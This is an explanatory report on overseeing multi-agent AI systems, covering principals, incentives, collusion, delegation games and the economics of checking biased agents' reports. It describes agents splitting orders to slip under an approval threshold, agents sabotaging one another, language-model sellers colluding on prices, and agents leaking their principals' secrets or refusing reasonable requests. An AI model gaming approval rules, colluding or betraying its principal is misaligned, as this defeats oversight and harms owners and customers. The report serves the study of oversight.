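# Oversight of multi-agent AI systems: when principals share objectives and when their incentives conflict

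## Agents, principals and the ways their interests can differ

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that affect one another's work. Overseeing one means being able to see what the agents do, understand it and step in. Much of this depends on whom each agent works for. A company can give orders to its own agents but not to a supplier's agent, and it has to allow for the possibility that the supplier's agent may misreport something to get a better price.

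Research on multi-agent risks is at an early stage, and so is the use of multi-agent systems. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 published classifications of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository* and found multi-agent risks in only 7 per cent of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a task to others.

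But agents can also meet without anyone planning it, through a shared calendar or document, so an organisation may have a multi-agent system it never set out to build. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) mentions a security incident that year in which OpenAI agents met in a shared store of software packages, and most of the agents active there took part in an attack.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from other systems by a repeating cycle in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. A program that passes text through a fixed series of prompts has no such cycle, so it does not count. Two running copies of one design count as two agents, because each works from its own information.

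A *principal*, a term from economics, is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), for example, applies it to an agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. This usage is helpful for studying delegation, but it obscures the risk, which overseers need to keep in mind, that a coordinating agent may itself depart from what its owner wanted. It is safer to treat the coordinator as one more agent and keep the word "principal" for people and organisations.

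A principal's *objective* is the outcome it wants. An agent's *incentive* is what its instructions, training or rewards push it to do. A shop owner whose objective is profit might tell an agent to keep the shelves full, which is sometimes unprofitable.

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene. A *control* is a safeguard that supports oversight or limits harm directly. Some controls, such as spending limits, prevent failures. Others, such as automatic halts, contain failures already under way. Logs and identity records support these other controls. A *governance mechanism* is a rule or institution that shapes how agents deal with each other, such as a contract, a reputation record or a dispute procedure. The line between controls and governance mechanisms is not sharp, since a penalty clause, for example, is a control within a contract.

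### Three arrangements of principals

In a *common-principal system*, every agent acts for the same person or organisation. In a *multi-principal system*, agents act for different people or organisations, and it matters whether those principals share an objective or have conflicting ones.

Principals strictly share an objective only when their preferences are identical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that much later work borrows, distinguishes identical preferences from symmetric ones. Teammates who win or lose a prize together have identical preferences, while the preferences of two contestants for a single prize are symmetric but conflict, because each wants to be the one who wins. Even teammates usually care a little about who scores, so principals rarely have exactly the same objective, and in practice the label covers cases that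 come close. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on the same road, where a collision would harm either side far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it.

Complete opposition is uncommon as well. A buyer and a seller both gain if the sale goes through, but they disagree about the price. Conflicts between principals therefore vary widely in degree, and an overseer has to estimate how far apart their objectives are.

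Qian, Fang and Li (2026), who propose *MPAC*, a protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, identify three changes when a second principal is involved. Nobody can settle a disagreement by giving an order to everyone. Agents can no longer assume that the others are competent, honest and working under the same policies. Records of who did what have to satisfy every principal, each of whom may want to check them independently. Most of this holds even when the principals agree. A shared objective removes a motive for cheating, but two charities running one relief effort may still have nobody who can tell both sets of agents to stop.

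It is not always clear whether a system is multi-principal or common-principal. In the leading example in Qian and colleagues, two engineers work on one software team, and one engineer's agent repairs a security bug while the other's reorganises the same files. The paper classes this as multi-principal because neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. But the engineers' employer has authority over both agents, so from the employer's position the system is common-principal. Both readings seem defensible. For choosing controls, the useful test is probably whether someone with authority over both agents can act before the damage is done.

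*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a single agent that serves several users with different interests, so an action that helps one user may harm another. A diagram that assigns each agent one owner would not show this conflict between principals.

### What principals want and what agents pursue

Qian and colleagues describe the agents of a single principal as sharing a "trust domain", in which each agent can assume that the others are correct and well-intentioned. This assumption is convenient for designers, but it can be false.

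*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retail company with a stock agent that has to keep products available and a cash-flow agent that has to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. When a product occasionally sells out, the stock agent raises its orders to hold a three-month reserve, and the cash-flow agent responds by delaying purchases. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash-flow agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own measures, but the company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between having too little stock and too much.

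The case is invented, but similar conflicts arise when two departments pursue rival targets. There is only one principal, which wants profit, so no objectives conflict. The conflict is between two incentives, each a poor proxy for profit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar behaviour in real agents. When Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, the agents sabotaged one another. It is still unclear how often this happens outside experiments, and so whether an owner can treat its agents as a team.

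Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still conflict with one another when their principals disagree. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user cannot by itself prevent conflict. An overseer therefore has to ask separately whether the principals agree and whether each agent pursues what its principal wants, because a reassuring answer to one question is little evidence about the other.

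### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together successfully. Drivers, for example, can safely keep left or keep right, but only if they all keep to the same side. The taxonomy includes a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model. One copy was trained on American driving rules to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

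Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become better at communicating and at predicting each other. More recent evidence only partly supports this. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. Agents running on two older Claude models produced many conflicting code changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files, which took little teamwork. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted.

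In the taxonomy, *conflict* is a broad technical term for any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. War and lawsuits are examples. On a smaller scale, so is an AI assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, tables stand empty while people go without dinner.

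The definition omits a loss that principals care about. If a supplier's agent talks a buyer's agent into a ruinously high price, the deal does not count as a conflict as long as it wastes nothing, because any lower price would leave the supplier worse off. Someone choosing controls on behalf of one party needs a broader definition, under which conflict is any harm that arises because agents pursue incompatible goals.

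*Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Research summarised by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station and by 28 per cent in those with exactly two. The most likely explanation is that the programs learned not to undercut each other, so drivers paid more. Language-model agents can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight profit-seeking agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

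At first glance, each failure seems to fit one or two of the three arrangements. Miscoordination arises among agents that have one principal, or several principals who share an objective. Conflict arises when principals have different objectives. Collusion in its classic form also arises in that case, since price fixing requires rivals.

The taxonomy matches the arrangements only loosely because it classifies failures by what the agents pursue, while the arrangements describe what the principals want. The stock agent and the cash-flow agent were in conflict even though they worked for the same company. The agents in another Anthropic experiment were arguably in conflict too. They managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

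Agents can collude even when their principals are not rivals. Hammond and colleagues extend the term "collusion" to agents with compatible goals that work together in ways nobody wanted, and *Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion within cooperative systems. An owner who has one agent check another's work is relying on the two not to collude. Miscoordination also occurs between rivals. A buyer and a seller who have settled every term can still lose a shipment because their agents read a date differently.

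Some failures have nothing to do with goals, and Hammond and colleagues treat these separately, as matters of incompetence or vulnerability. In another hypothetical case, from Reid and colleagues (2025), every agent is trying to help, but a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Purchasing, production and logistics agents act on the figure, and the company commits millions to goods it cannot sell.

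Papers use these terms differently. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) illustrates miscoordination with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so. Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict. The label matters because different problems need different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination but not conflict or collusion, which result from the agents' goals. The distinction is sound, although the paper overstates it in saying that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably" misbehave if they gain from it. A shared message format would not have reconciled the stock agent with the cash-flow agent, but changing their targets might have.

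### A retailer's order record

A hypothetical retailer runs five agents, one each to forecast demand, place purchase orders, manage the warehouse, set prices and arrange deliveries. Each agent keeps its own copy of a shared order record, which lists the items, quantity, price and due date of each of the company's orders. When one agent changes its copy, it sends the change to the others so that all five copies match. The retailer is the only principal. It configured the agents, can read all their logs and can switch any of them off.

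Later, several suppliers ask to connect their own agents. These agents would also keep copies of the record and write to it, confirming quantities and revising delivery dates. Like the retailer, the suppliers want the orders to go through. But they also want higher prices, and each would rather have a competitor's delivery run late than its own. The retailer cannot inspect the new agents or switch them off. Before it lets the first one write to the record, it has to decide which existing controls to keep, which to replace and which new ones to add.

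## Establishing whose interests each agent serves and how far they conflict

To choose controls for the order record, the retailer needs to know what each agent that writes to the record is working for. A list of owners helps, but it would not have revealed the clash between the stock agent and the cash-flow agent, because they had the same owner. An assessor can learn more by asking who instructs each agent, who bears the loss if it does badly, what its training rewarded, and which resources it shares with other agents. The assessor can then compare the answers and mark every pair of agents that cannot both succeed.

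### Four questions about each agent

An agent often takes instructions from more than one party. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Anthropic has the highest authority. It also wants Claude to benefit both operators and users, which is harder when their interests conflict, as they may when Claude, working for a shop, discusses a refund with a customer.

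The list should include agents that nobody planned for. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may build a system to deal with human customers or suppliers and overlook the possibility that some now use their own agents. The organisation then wrongly believes it governs every agent involved.

Losses usually fall on whoever gives the instructions. For example, a traveller might instruct a booking agent that belongs to a travel site, which earns commission on every room. If the agent picks an overpriced hotel, the traveller pays and the site profits. The agent loses nothing either way, and the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter it as it would a human buyer.

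Training matters because developers mostly train language models to help whoever is talking to them, which in a negotiation is the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but wants that kept secret. The other party probes, flatters and invents deadlines. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their own principal's reasonable requests rather than by revealing secrets. Li and Shi also tried to make models more loyal through instructions and further training, but the changes that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals.

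Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. But *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports similar lapses, including a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints. An assessor should therefore read an agent's instructions and also test it against a pushy counterparty.

Agents can conflict over shared resources even when their principal has only one aim. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily allowance of credits for an outside service. Each agent does better on its own task by using the service freely, so the team uses up the allowance early and every agent stalls, including those that used little.

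For the retailer, part of the completed list might look like this:

| Agent | Takes instructions from | Who bears the loss | What earns it a good score | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Retailer | Retailer | Low cost per item | Order record, warehouse space |
| Warehouse | Retailer | Retailer | Free space, quick handling | Order record, warehouse space |
| Supplier X's agent | Supplier X | Supplier X, and the retailer if goods arrive late | High prices, early unloading | Order record, loading bay |
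| Supplier Y's agent | Supplier Y | Supplier Y, and the retailer if goods arrive late | High prices, early unloading | Order record, loading bay |

Four pairs of agents should be marked as having conflicting interests. A bulk order lowers the purchasing agent's cost per item but fills the warehouse agent's space. The purchasing agent also wants lower prices than either supplier's agent does, and the two suppliers' agents cannot both have the first unloading slot of the day. The retailer can resolve the conflict between purchasing and warehousing by changing how it scores its own agents, but it cannot change how the suppliers score theirs.

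A mark shows only that a conflict exists. To judge how serious it is, an assessor needs some idea of how much each party values each outcome.

### Two cars and two roads

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to measure such conflicts. In a *delegation game*, each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. The model consists of two games with the same moves, one with payoffs that represent what the agents pursue and one with payoffs that represent how much the principals value the outcomes.

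Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between route A, a motorway, and route B, a road along the beach. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. The cars' payoffs, with car 1's first, are therefore:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

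Suppose for now that each passenger wants exactly what their car pursues. If the other car is on A, a car gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking B. If the other car is on B, it gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Route A is better either way, so both cars take it and average 3. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. The difference of 1 is the *welfare regret*, the gap between the best average outcome the principals could have had and the one they got.

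Each passenger would ideally have route A to themselves, which would give an average of 6, but no control can achieve that because only one car can be alone on the road. Better arrangements can raise the average from 3 to 4, and the remaining gap to 6 comes from the conflict itself.

The cars cannot recover it by talking alone. Car 2 could promise to take B, but car 1 has no reason to believe the promise, because car 2 gains 1 by breaking it once car 1 is on A.

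A charge for sharing route A works if it is greater than 1. With a charge of 1.50, a car that joins the other on A ends up with 1.50, less than the 2 it would get on B. The cars then do best by splitting up, and neither pays the charge. They still have to settle which of them gets the better route, and talking now helps because neither gains by breaking an agreement. Without an agreement, both might still choose A and pay.

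The car on A could instead pay the other car to take B. The payment has to be more than 1, or the car on B would be better off sharing A, and less than 3, or the car on A would be better off sharing. If the payment is 2, each car ends up with 4. The promise to pay must also be binding, because the car on A would otherwise do better to keep the money once the other had turned off. How well such contracts hold between real agents is an empirical question.

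If both cars instead pursue the average of the two passengers' payoffs, neither gains by crowding the other. Each car scores 4 if they split up, 3 if they share A and 0 if they share B. They need only agree who goes where, and a single message or a fixed rule, such as giving A to the car with the lower registration number, is enough. The same roads and congestion previously required a charge or a contract.

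### Measuring loyalty, competence and cooperation

In the paper's full example, the passengers do not want quite what their cars pursue. The first passenger likes the beach road. The passengers' payoffs are:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1 takes B | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The cars were competing for the motorway, which only one passenger particularly wanted. When both cars take it, the passengers average 2.5. They would average 5 if car 1 took the beach road and car 2 the motorway. If car 1 followed its passenger's wishes, it would never do worse by taking the beach road, so no charge or contract would be necessary.

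*Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. The raw payoffs cannot simply be subtracted from each other, because the same preferences can appear as different numbers: doubling every payoff changes no choice. Sourbut and colleagues therefore first put both sets on a common scale, by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of their size. For agent i, the formula is then

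IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖

where uᵢ stands for the agent's rescaled payoffs, ûᵢ for its principal's, and the bars for the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

This example uses the largest difference at any outcome as the distance to keep the arithmetic simple, though the paper prefers other distances for its general results. Car 1's rescaled payoffs for the outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, where the first letter is car 1's route. Its passenger's rescaled payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference is 4/3, at BA, so car 1 scores 1 − ⅔, or ⅓. Car 2 scores ⅚.

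*Individual capability* measures how well an agent pursues its own preferences, whatever they are. It is 1 if the agent makes its best response to what the others do, and 0 if it makes its worst response. An agent can be highly capable but badly aligned, as car 1 is when it secures the motorway for a passenger who wanted the beach.

*Collective alignment* measures how much the members of a group agree. It equals 1 minus the average distance between each member's rescaled payoffs and those of the group as a whole, with more weight given to members who have more at stake. The two cars score ⅓ and their passengers score ⅝, so in this case the principals agree more than their agents do.

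*Collective capability* measures how much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid, by whatever means. The baseline is the worst *equilibrium*, the worst combination of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. For two fully competent cars, the worst equilibrium averages 3 and the best outcome averages 4. A collective capability of 0 guarantees them an average of only 3, while 0.5 guarantees 3.5 and 1 guarantees 4.

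Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a good score on one is no evidence about the others.

### How much the principals can lose

The paper's main theorem puts a ceiling on welfare regret. In words, the principals lose at most the cost of disloyal agents, plus the cost of the agents' mistakes, plus the cost of their failure to cooperate, plus a correction for agents that give some principals the wrong weight. In symbols:

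Wₘₐₓ − W ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(wₘₐₓ − w₀)] + R

W is the principals' average payoff and w is the agents'. The sum on the right is the loss from disloyalty, where Mᵢ is the size of principal i's stakes, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. In the worst equilibrium, the agents' average payoff is w₀ if they are perfectly competent and wₑ at their actual competence, so w₀ − wₑ is the loss from mistakes. CC is collective capability, r converts the agents' units into the principals', and R is the correction for weighting.

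When two competent cars pursue exactly what their passengers want, there is no disloyalty, there are no mistakes and the units match, so regret is at most (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). If the cars cannot cooperate at all, this limit is 1, which equals the loss in the example.

The most important consequence for oversight is that perfectly loyal and competent agents can still lose their principals almost everything. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms' agents can each honour a deal or cheat. If both honour it, each firm gets 99. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, its firm gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, cheating earns an agent's firm 1 more, so both agents cheat and each firm gets 1 instead of 99. Moving the 99 closer to 100 and the 1 closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to the full range of payoffs, and multiplying every payoff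 can make the loss as large as one likes. An auditor who examined each agent separately would find nothing wrong, because each made the best choice for its firm given what the other did.

Near agreement between the principals does not help much. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value. It pays both owners the lower figure, plus a small bonus for whoever named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Both owners want high claims, but each gains by going just below the other, so if both reason strictly, they end up at the lowest claim allowed. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the regret approaches the whole range. This is a worst case, since agents that stopped undercutting each other early would do better, but an overseer could not count on them to stop.

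Even when welfare regret is large, a small change in incentives can be enough to remove it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures conflict by the largest share of its own reward that each party can keep, giving the rest to the others, if cooperation is to be its best choice whatever the others do. For the two firms that share is about 99 per cent, so if each gave the other slightly more than 1 per cent of its takings, both would do best to honour the deal. At the other extreme, the parties have to pool all their rewards and divide them equally. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps. The measure complements welfare regret, which shows how much is at stake but not how strong an incentive is needed to save it.

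Perfect scores for loyalty, competence and cooperation guarantee that no principal could do better without another doing worse, but they don't guarantee the highest average payoff for the principals. The first passenger's payoffs range over only 2 points and the second's over 6, while both cars' payoffs range over 6. Two cars that maximised the sum of their own payoffs could therefore give the first passenger's mild preference as much weight as the second's strong one.

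Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the upper bound on the loss became looser. The results support the mathematics, but the experiments involved no AI systems, so they are not evidence about how language-model agents behave.

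### What the model leaves out

The model gives each principal exactly one agent, but the retailer has five. An assessor could list the retailer as five principals with identical payoffs, but once a supplier joined, the average would count the retailer's interests five times and the supplier's once unless someone corrected the weights.

One agent may also serve several principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* argues that such an agent in effect has to combine its users' interests into a single score, much as a social planner would. Individual alignment then has no clear meaning, because there is no single set of preferences to compare with the agent's. The score may also weight users' interests in a way that nobody chose.

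Principals in the model never act, so it leaves out human intervention, which is a large part of oversight. The retailer, for example, could not cancel an order or switch off an agent halfway through. Sourbut and colleagues list both this limitation and the one-to-one pairing as topics for later work.

The most serious practical difficulty is that the assessor starts without knowing the agents' payoffs. The assessor can ask the agents what they prefer, and their answers are at least consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted further choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what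 it will work for.

Inferring agents' goals from their behaviour raises a different problem, since a bad choice may reflect either the wrong goal or a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two by using models' play in three social dilemmas to estimate what they value and how far they fall short of pursuing it. It then checks whether the estimates predict behaviour in new situations and in the other games. This seems the more promising approach for an assessor, though a supplier's agent may behave differently over a real contract than in a test.

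Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate their measures from samples of play in 100 random games, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. They assumed that the observer could see everyone's payoffs for the sampled outcomes, whereas the retailer could not see its suppliers' payoffs. To judge capability, an observer also has to know what the agents could have achieved, which can't be learned from agents that always perform at the same level. The paper's solution requires watching the agents act both separately and together.

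An assessor who cannot get exact payoffs can often use ranges instead. In the two-car example, a car gains 1 by joining the other on A instead of taking B, so the charge has to exceed 1. An overseer who knew only that this gain lay between 0.50 and 1.50 could set the charge at 2. Similarly, the retailer may not know what an early unloading slot is worth to each supplier, but if it can put an upper limit on the value, it can set the penalty for a false delivery date far enough above that limit to allow for the chance that a false date goes unnoticed. Checking the suppliers' reports makes false dates more likely to be noticed, and is more useful the further the suppliers' interests diverge from the retailer's.

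## How much checking is worth as interests diverge

Economists studied how much checking is worth in firms and public bodies long before there were AI agents to oversee. They measure the value of a check by comparing the principal's losses with and without it. Their models are simple, and some of the assumptions fit software badly, but the models explain why checking matters less, though still a little, when agents share an objective.

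### When everyone wants the same outcome

Team theory, which Marschak and Radner (1972) set out in *Economic Theory of Teams*, deals with people who share an objective but know different things. Groves (1973) explains in *Incentives in Teams* that such a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. They only have to settle who observes what, who tells whom, and how each member should act on what they know. A message is worth sending if it improves decisions enough to justify the resources used to send it.

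Suppose a supplier offers the retailer a bulk discount every day. The retailer gains $200 from a bulk order if the warehouse has room, but loses $100 if it has to rent space. The warehouse has room on half the days, and only the warehouse agent knows which. Without that information, the purchasing agent does best to order in bulk every day, for an average gain of $50. If the warehouse agent reports which days have room, the purchasing agent can order in bulk only on those days. The average gain then rises to $100, so the report is worth up to $50 a day.

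This assumes the report is true. If the retailer scores the warehouse agent on free space, the agent does best by reporting a full warehouse every day. The purchasing agent learns nothing from a report that never changes, so the average falls back to $50. Groves describes the same problem in companies with several divisions, where a manager may send head office false information to benefit their own division.

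One remedy is to pay people for taking the right action, but the owner then has to know what that action was. Profit sharing requires the owner to know only the total result. In Groves's model any positive share is enough, because someone who gets even 1 per cent of the profit earns most when the company does. For divisions that affect each other only through head office, Groves also constructs pay rules that lead managers to report accurately even though head office cannot tell whether they have.

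The retailer could likewise score its warehouse agent on the company's profit. It can't do this for a supplier's agent, so it has to decide how much to rely on reports from an agent working toward a different outcome.

### What a biased report conveys

Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and the sender can say anything without penalty. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

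Suppose a supplier sees how its product sells in many shops, so its agent knows how many units the retailer ought to order. The right number could be anything from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. The supplier's agent would like the retailer to order more than that. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, works through this simple version of the model. If 1,000 units count as 1, m is the right order and y is the order the retailer places, the payoffs are:

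Retailer: −(y − m)²

Supplier's agent: −(y − m − b)²

Here b is the agent's *bias*, the amount by which its preferred order exceeds the retailer's. A bias of 0.05 means 50 extra units. Because payoffs fall with the square of the error, an order that is 100 units off lowers the payoff four times as much as one that is 50 units off.

If b is 0, the agent reports the exact number and the retailer orders it. If b is 0.05 and the retailer believes every report, the agent gains by adding 50. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares this to an adviser who favours military intervention and therefore describes every conflict as very serious. The retailer can't correct for this by subtracting 50 from each report, because the agent would then add 100. So the retailer can't rely on exact figures if there is any bias.

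The retailer can still rely on rough reports from the agent. Suppose the agent says only whether the right order lies between 0 and 133, between 133 and 467, or between 467 and 1,000, and the retailer orders the midpoint of that range, which is 67, 300 or 733. When the right order is exactly 133, the agent would like 183, which is equally far from 67 and 300, so it has no preference between reporting the first range and the second. The agent prefers an order of 67 when the right order is lower than 133, and an order of 300 when it is a little higher. The same reasoning applies at 467, so the agent never gains by naming the wrong range.

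The higher ranges have to be wider. An agent that wants large orders would always be tempted to claim high demand if the claim were precise, and a vague claim is less tempting because it may lead to an order larger than even the agent wants. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 200 units here. This limits how many ranges can fit. N ranges fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the report can distinguish at most three. The retailer's expected loss is then

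1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

which comes to about 0.016. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two ranges fit and the report conveys nothing. The retailer orders 500 whatever the agent says, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

These figures assume the most informative reporting possible. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the retailer ignores them. Jiang shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so both the supplier and the retailer do better when the agent's reports are more informative. A supplier may therefore welcome some checks on its agent, since they would make the agent's reports easier to believe.

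### Letting the agent decide

The retailer could instead let the supplier's agent place the order. The agent would order exactly what it wanted, which is b too many, and the retailer would lose b². Dessein (2002) compares the two options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. For the order example, the losses are:

| Bias b | Ranges a report can distinguish | Loss if the retailer decides after the report | Loss if the agent decides |
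|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figure | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Letting the agent decide is better for the retailer until b reaches about 0.29, and the agent's reports become uninformative before that point. So in this example, whenever a biased agent's report is informative, the retailer would do better to let the agent decide. This is because a retailer that keeps control loses the detail the agent holds back, and that loss is greater than the loss from a small, steady excess in its orders.

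Dessein shows that, in general, delegation is better as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A well-informed principal should therefore tolerate less bias. If the retailer already knew that the right order was between 400 and 600, it should stop delegating once the bias passed about 58 units, instead of 289.

Dessein also finds that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. This bears on the common practice of having a person approve an agent's proposals, because an agent that needs approval has a reason to shape its proposals to get it, much as the hypothetical stock agent split its orders into purchases of $9,999. But the result is not a reason to stop requiring approval for irreversible actions. The model assumes a bias of known size and a loss that grows smoothly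 with it, and a catastrophic action fits neither assumption. Delegation is also less advantageous when the only choice is to accept or reject, because following the agent's advice may then lead to the same result as letting it decide.

### What a check is worth

So far the supplier's agent has known the right order exactly. Suppose instead that it has an estimate, x, and that the right order is x + e. The error e averages zero whatever the estimate, and its variance is s². If the agent decides, it orders x + b and misses the right order by b − e. The retailer's expected loss is the average of the square of this:

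E[(b − e)²] = b² − 2bE[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term disappears because the errors average zero. A perfect check would reveal the right order in time for the retailer to place it, and so reduce the loss to zero. It is therefore worth b² + s², as long as letting the agent decide is the best option without a check.

The agent's errors add the same s² to the loss from every unchecked option, so the retailer should still stop delegating once the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that point, the retailer would ignore the agent and order 500, and a check would be worth 1/12 + s² whatever the bias.

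Some prices make this easier to apply. Suppose that missing the right order by 100 units costs the retailer $100, so that missing it by 50 costs $25, and that the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 50 units. A perfect check of one order is then worth:

| Extra units the agent wants | Value of the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | $25 |
| 50 | $50 |
| 100 | $125 |
| 200 | $425 |
| 289 or more | about $858 |

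If a check costs $40, the retailer should buy it for an agent biased toward 50 extra units, but not for one that shares its objective. Doubling the bias quadruples the part of the check's value that comes from conflict, while the $25 that comes from the agent's own errors stays the same. Shared objectives don't remove that $25, because an unbiased agent can still make mistakes, as the hypothetical forecasting agent did when it misread "10.5K" as "105K".

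Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the retailer has its own demand forecast that is typically off by 60 units, with errors unrelated to the supplier's. Ordering on that forecast alone would cost an average of $36, which is $14 less than relying on a supplier's agent that wants 50 extra units, even though the agent's estimate is more accurate. If the agent shared the retailer's objective, replacing its estimate would cost the retailer $11 more, but averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the better one, would cut the loss from $25 to about $15. The same forecast can therefore replace a biased agent's estimate or serve as a second opinion on an honest agent's. The second opinion is less useful if the two estimates tend to have the same errors, as those from two copies of one model might.

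A bias may also be occasional. If an agent orders faithfully 99 times in 100 and orders 500 units too many the other time, the average loss from its bias is 1 per cent of $2,500, or $25 per order, the same as from a steady excess of 50 units. But an assessor who examined 50 orders would probably see no bad ones and conclude that the agent had no bias.

The calculation counts only the orders that a check corrects, but checks can also discourage false reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers senders who are worse off if they lie, for example because random audits carry penalties. An audit of one order in ten corrects at most a tenth of the orders directly, but a large enough penalty can make the rest more accurate too.

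### Shared rewards and hidden effort

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that a team can also fail because its members don't try hard enough, even when all of them are paid from the same result.

Suppose five people work together, and each adds e to the team's output by putting in effort e, at a personal cost of e²/2. The team does best when each person's effort is 1, because beyond that a little more effort costs more than it adds. Output is then 5, effort costs 2.5 in total, and the team is 2.5 better off.

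Now suppose they divide the output equally. Each person bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only a fifth of what it adds, and so chooses e to maximise

e/5 − e²/2

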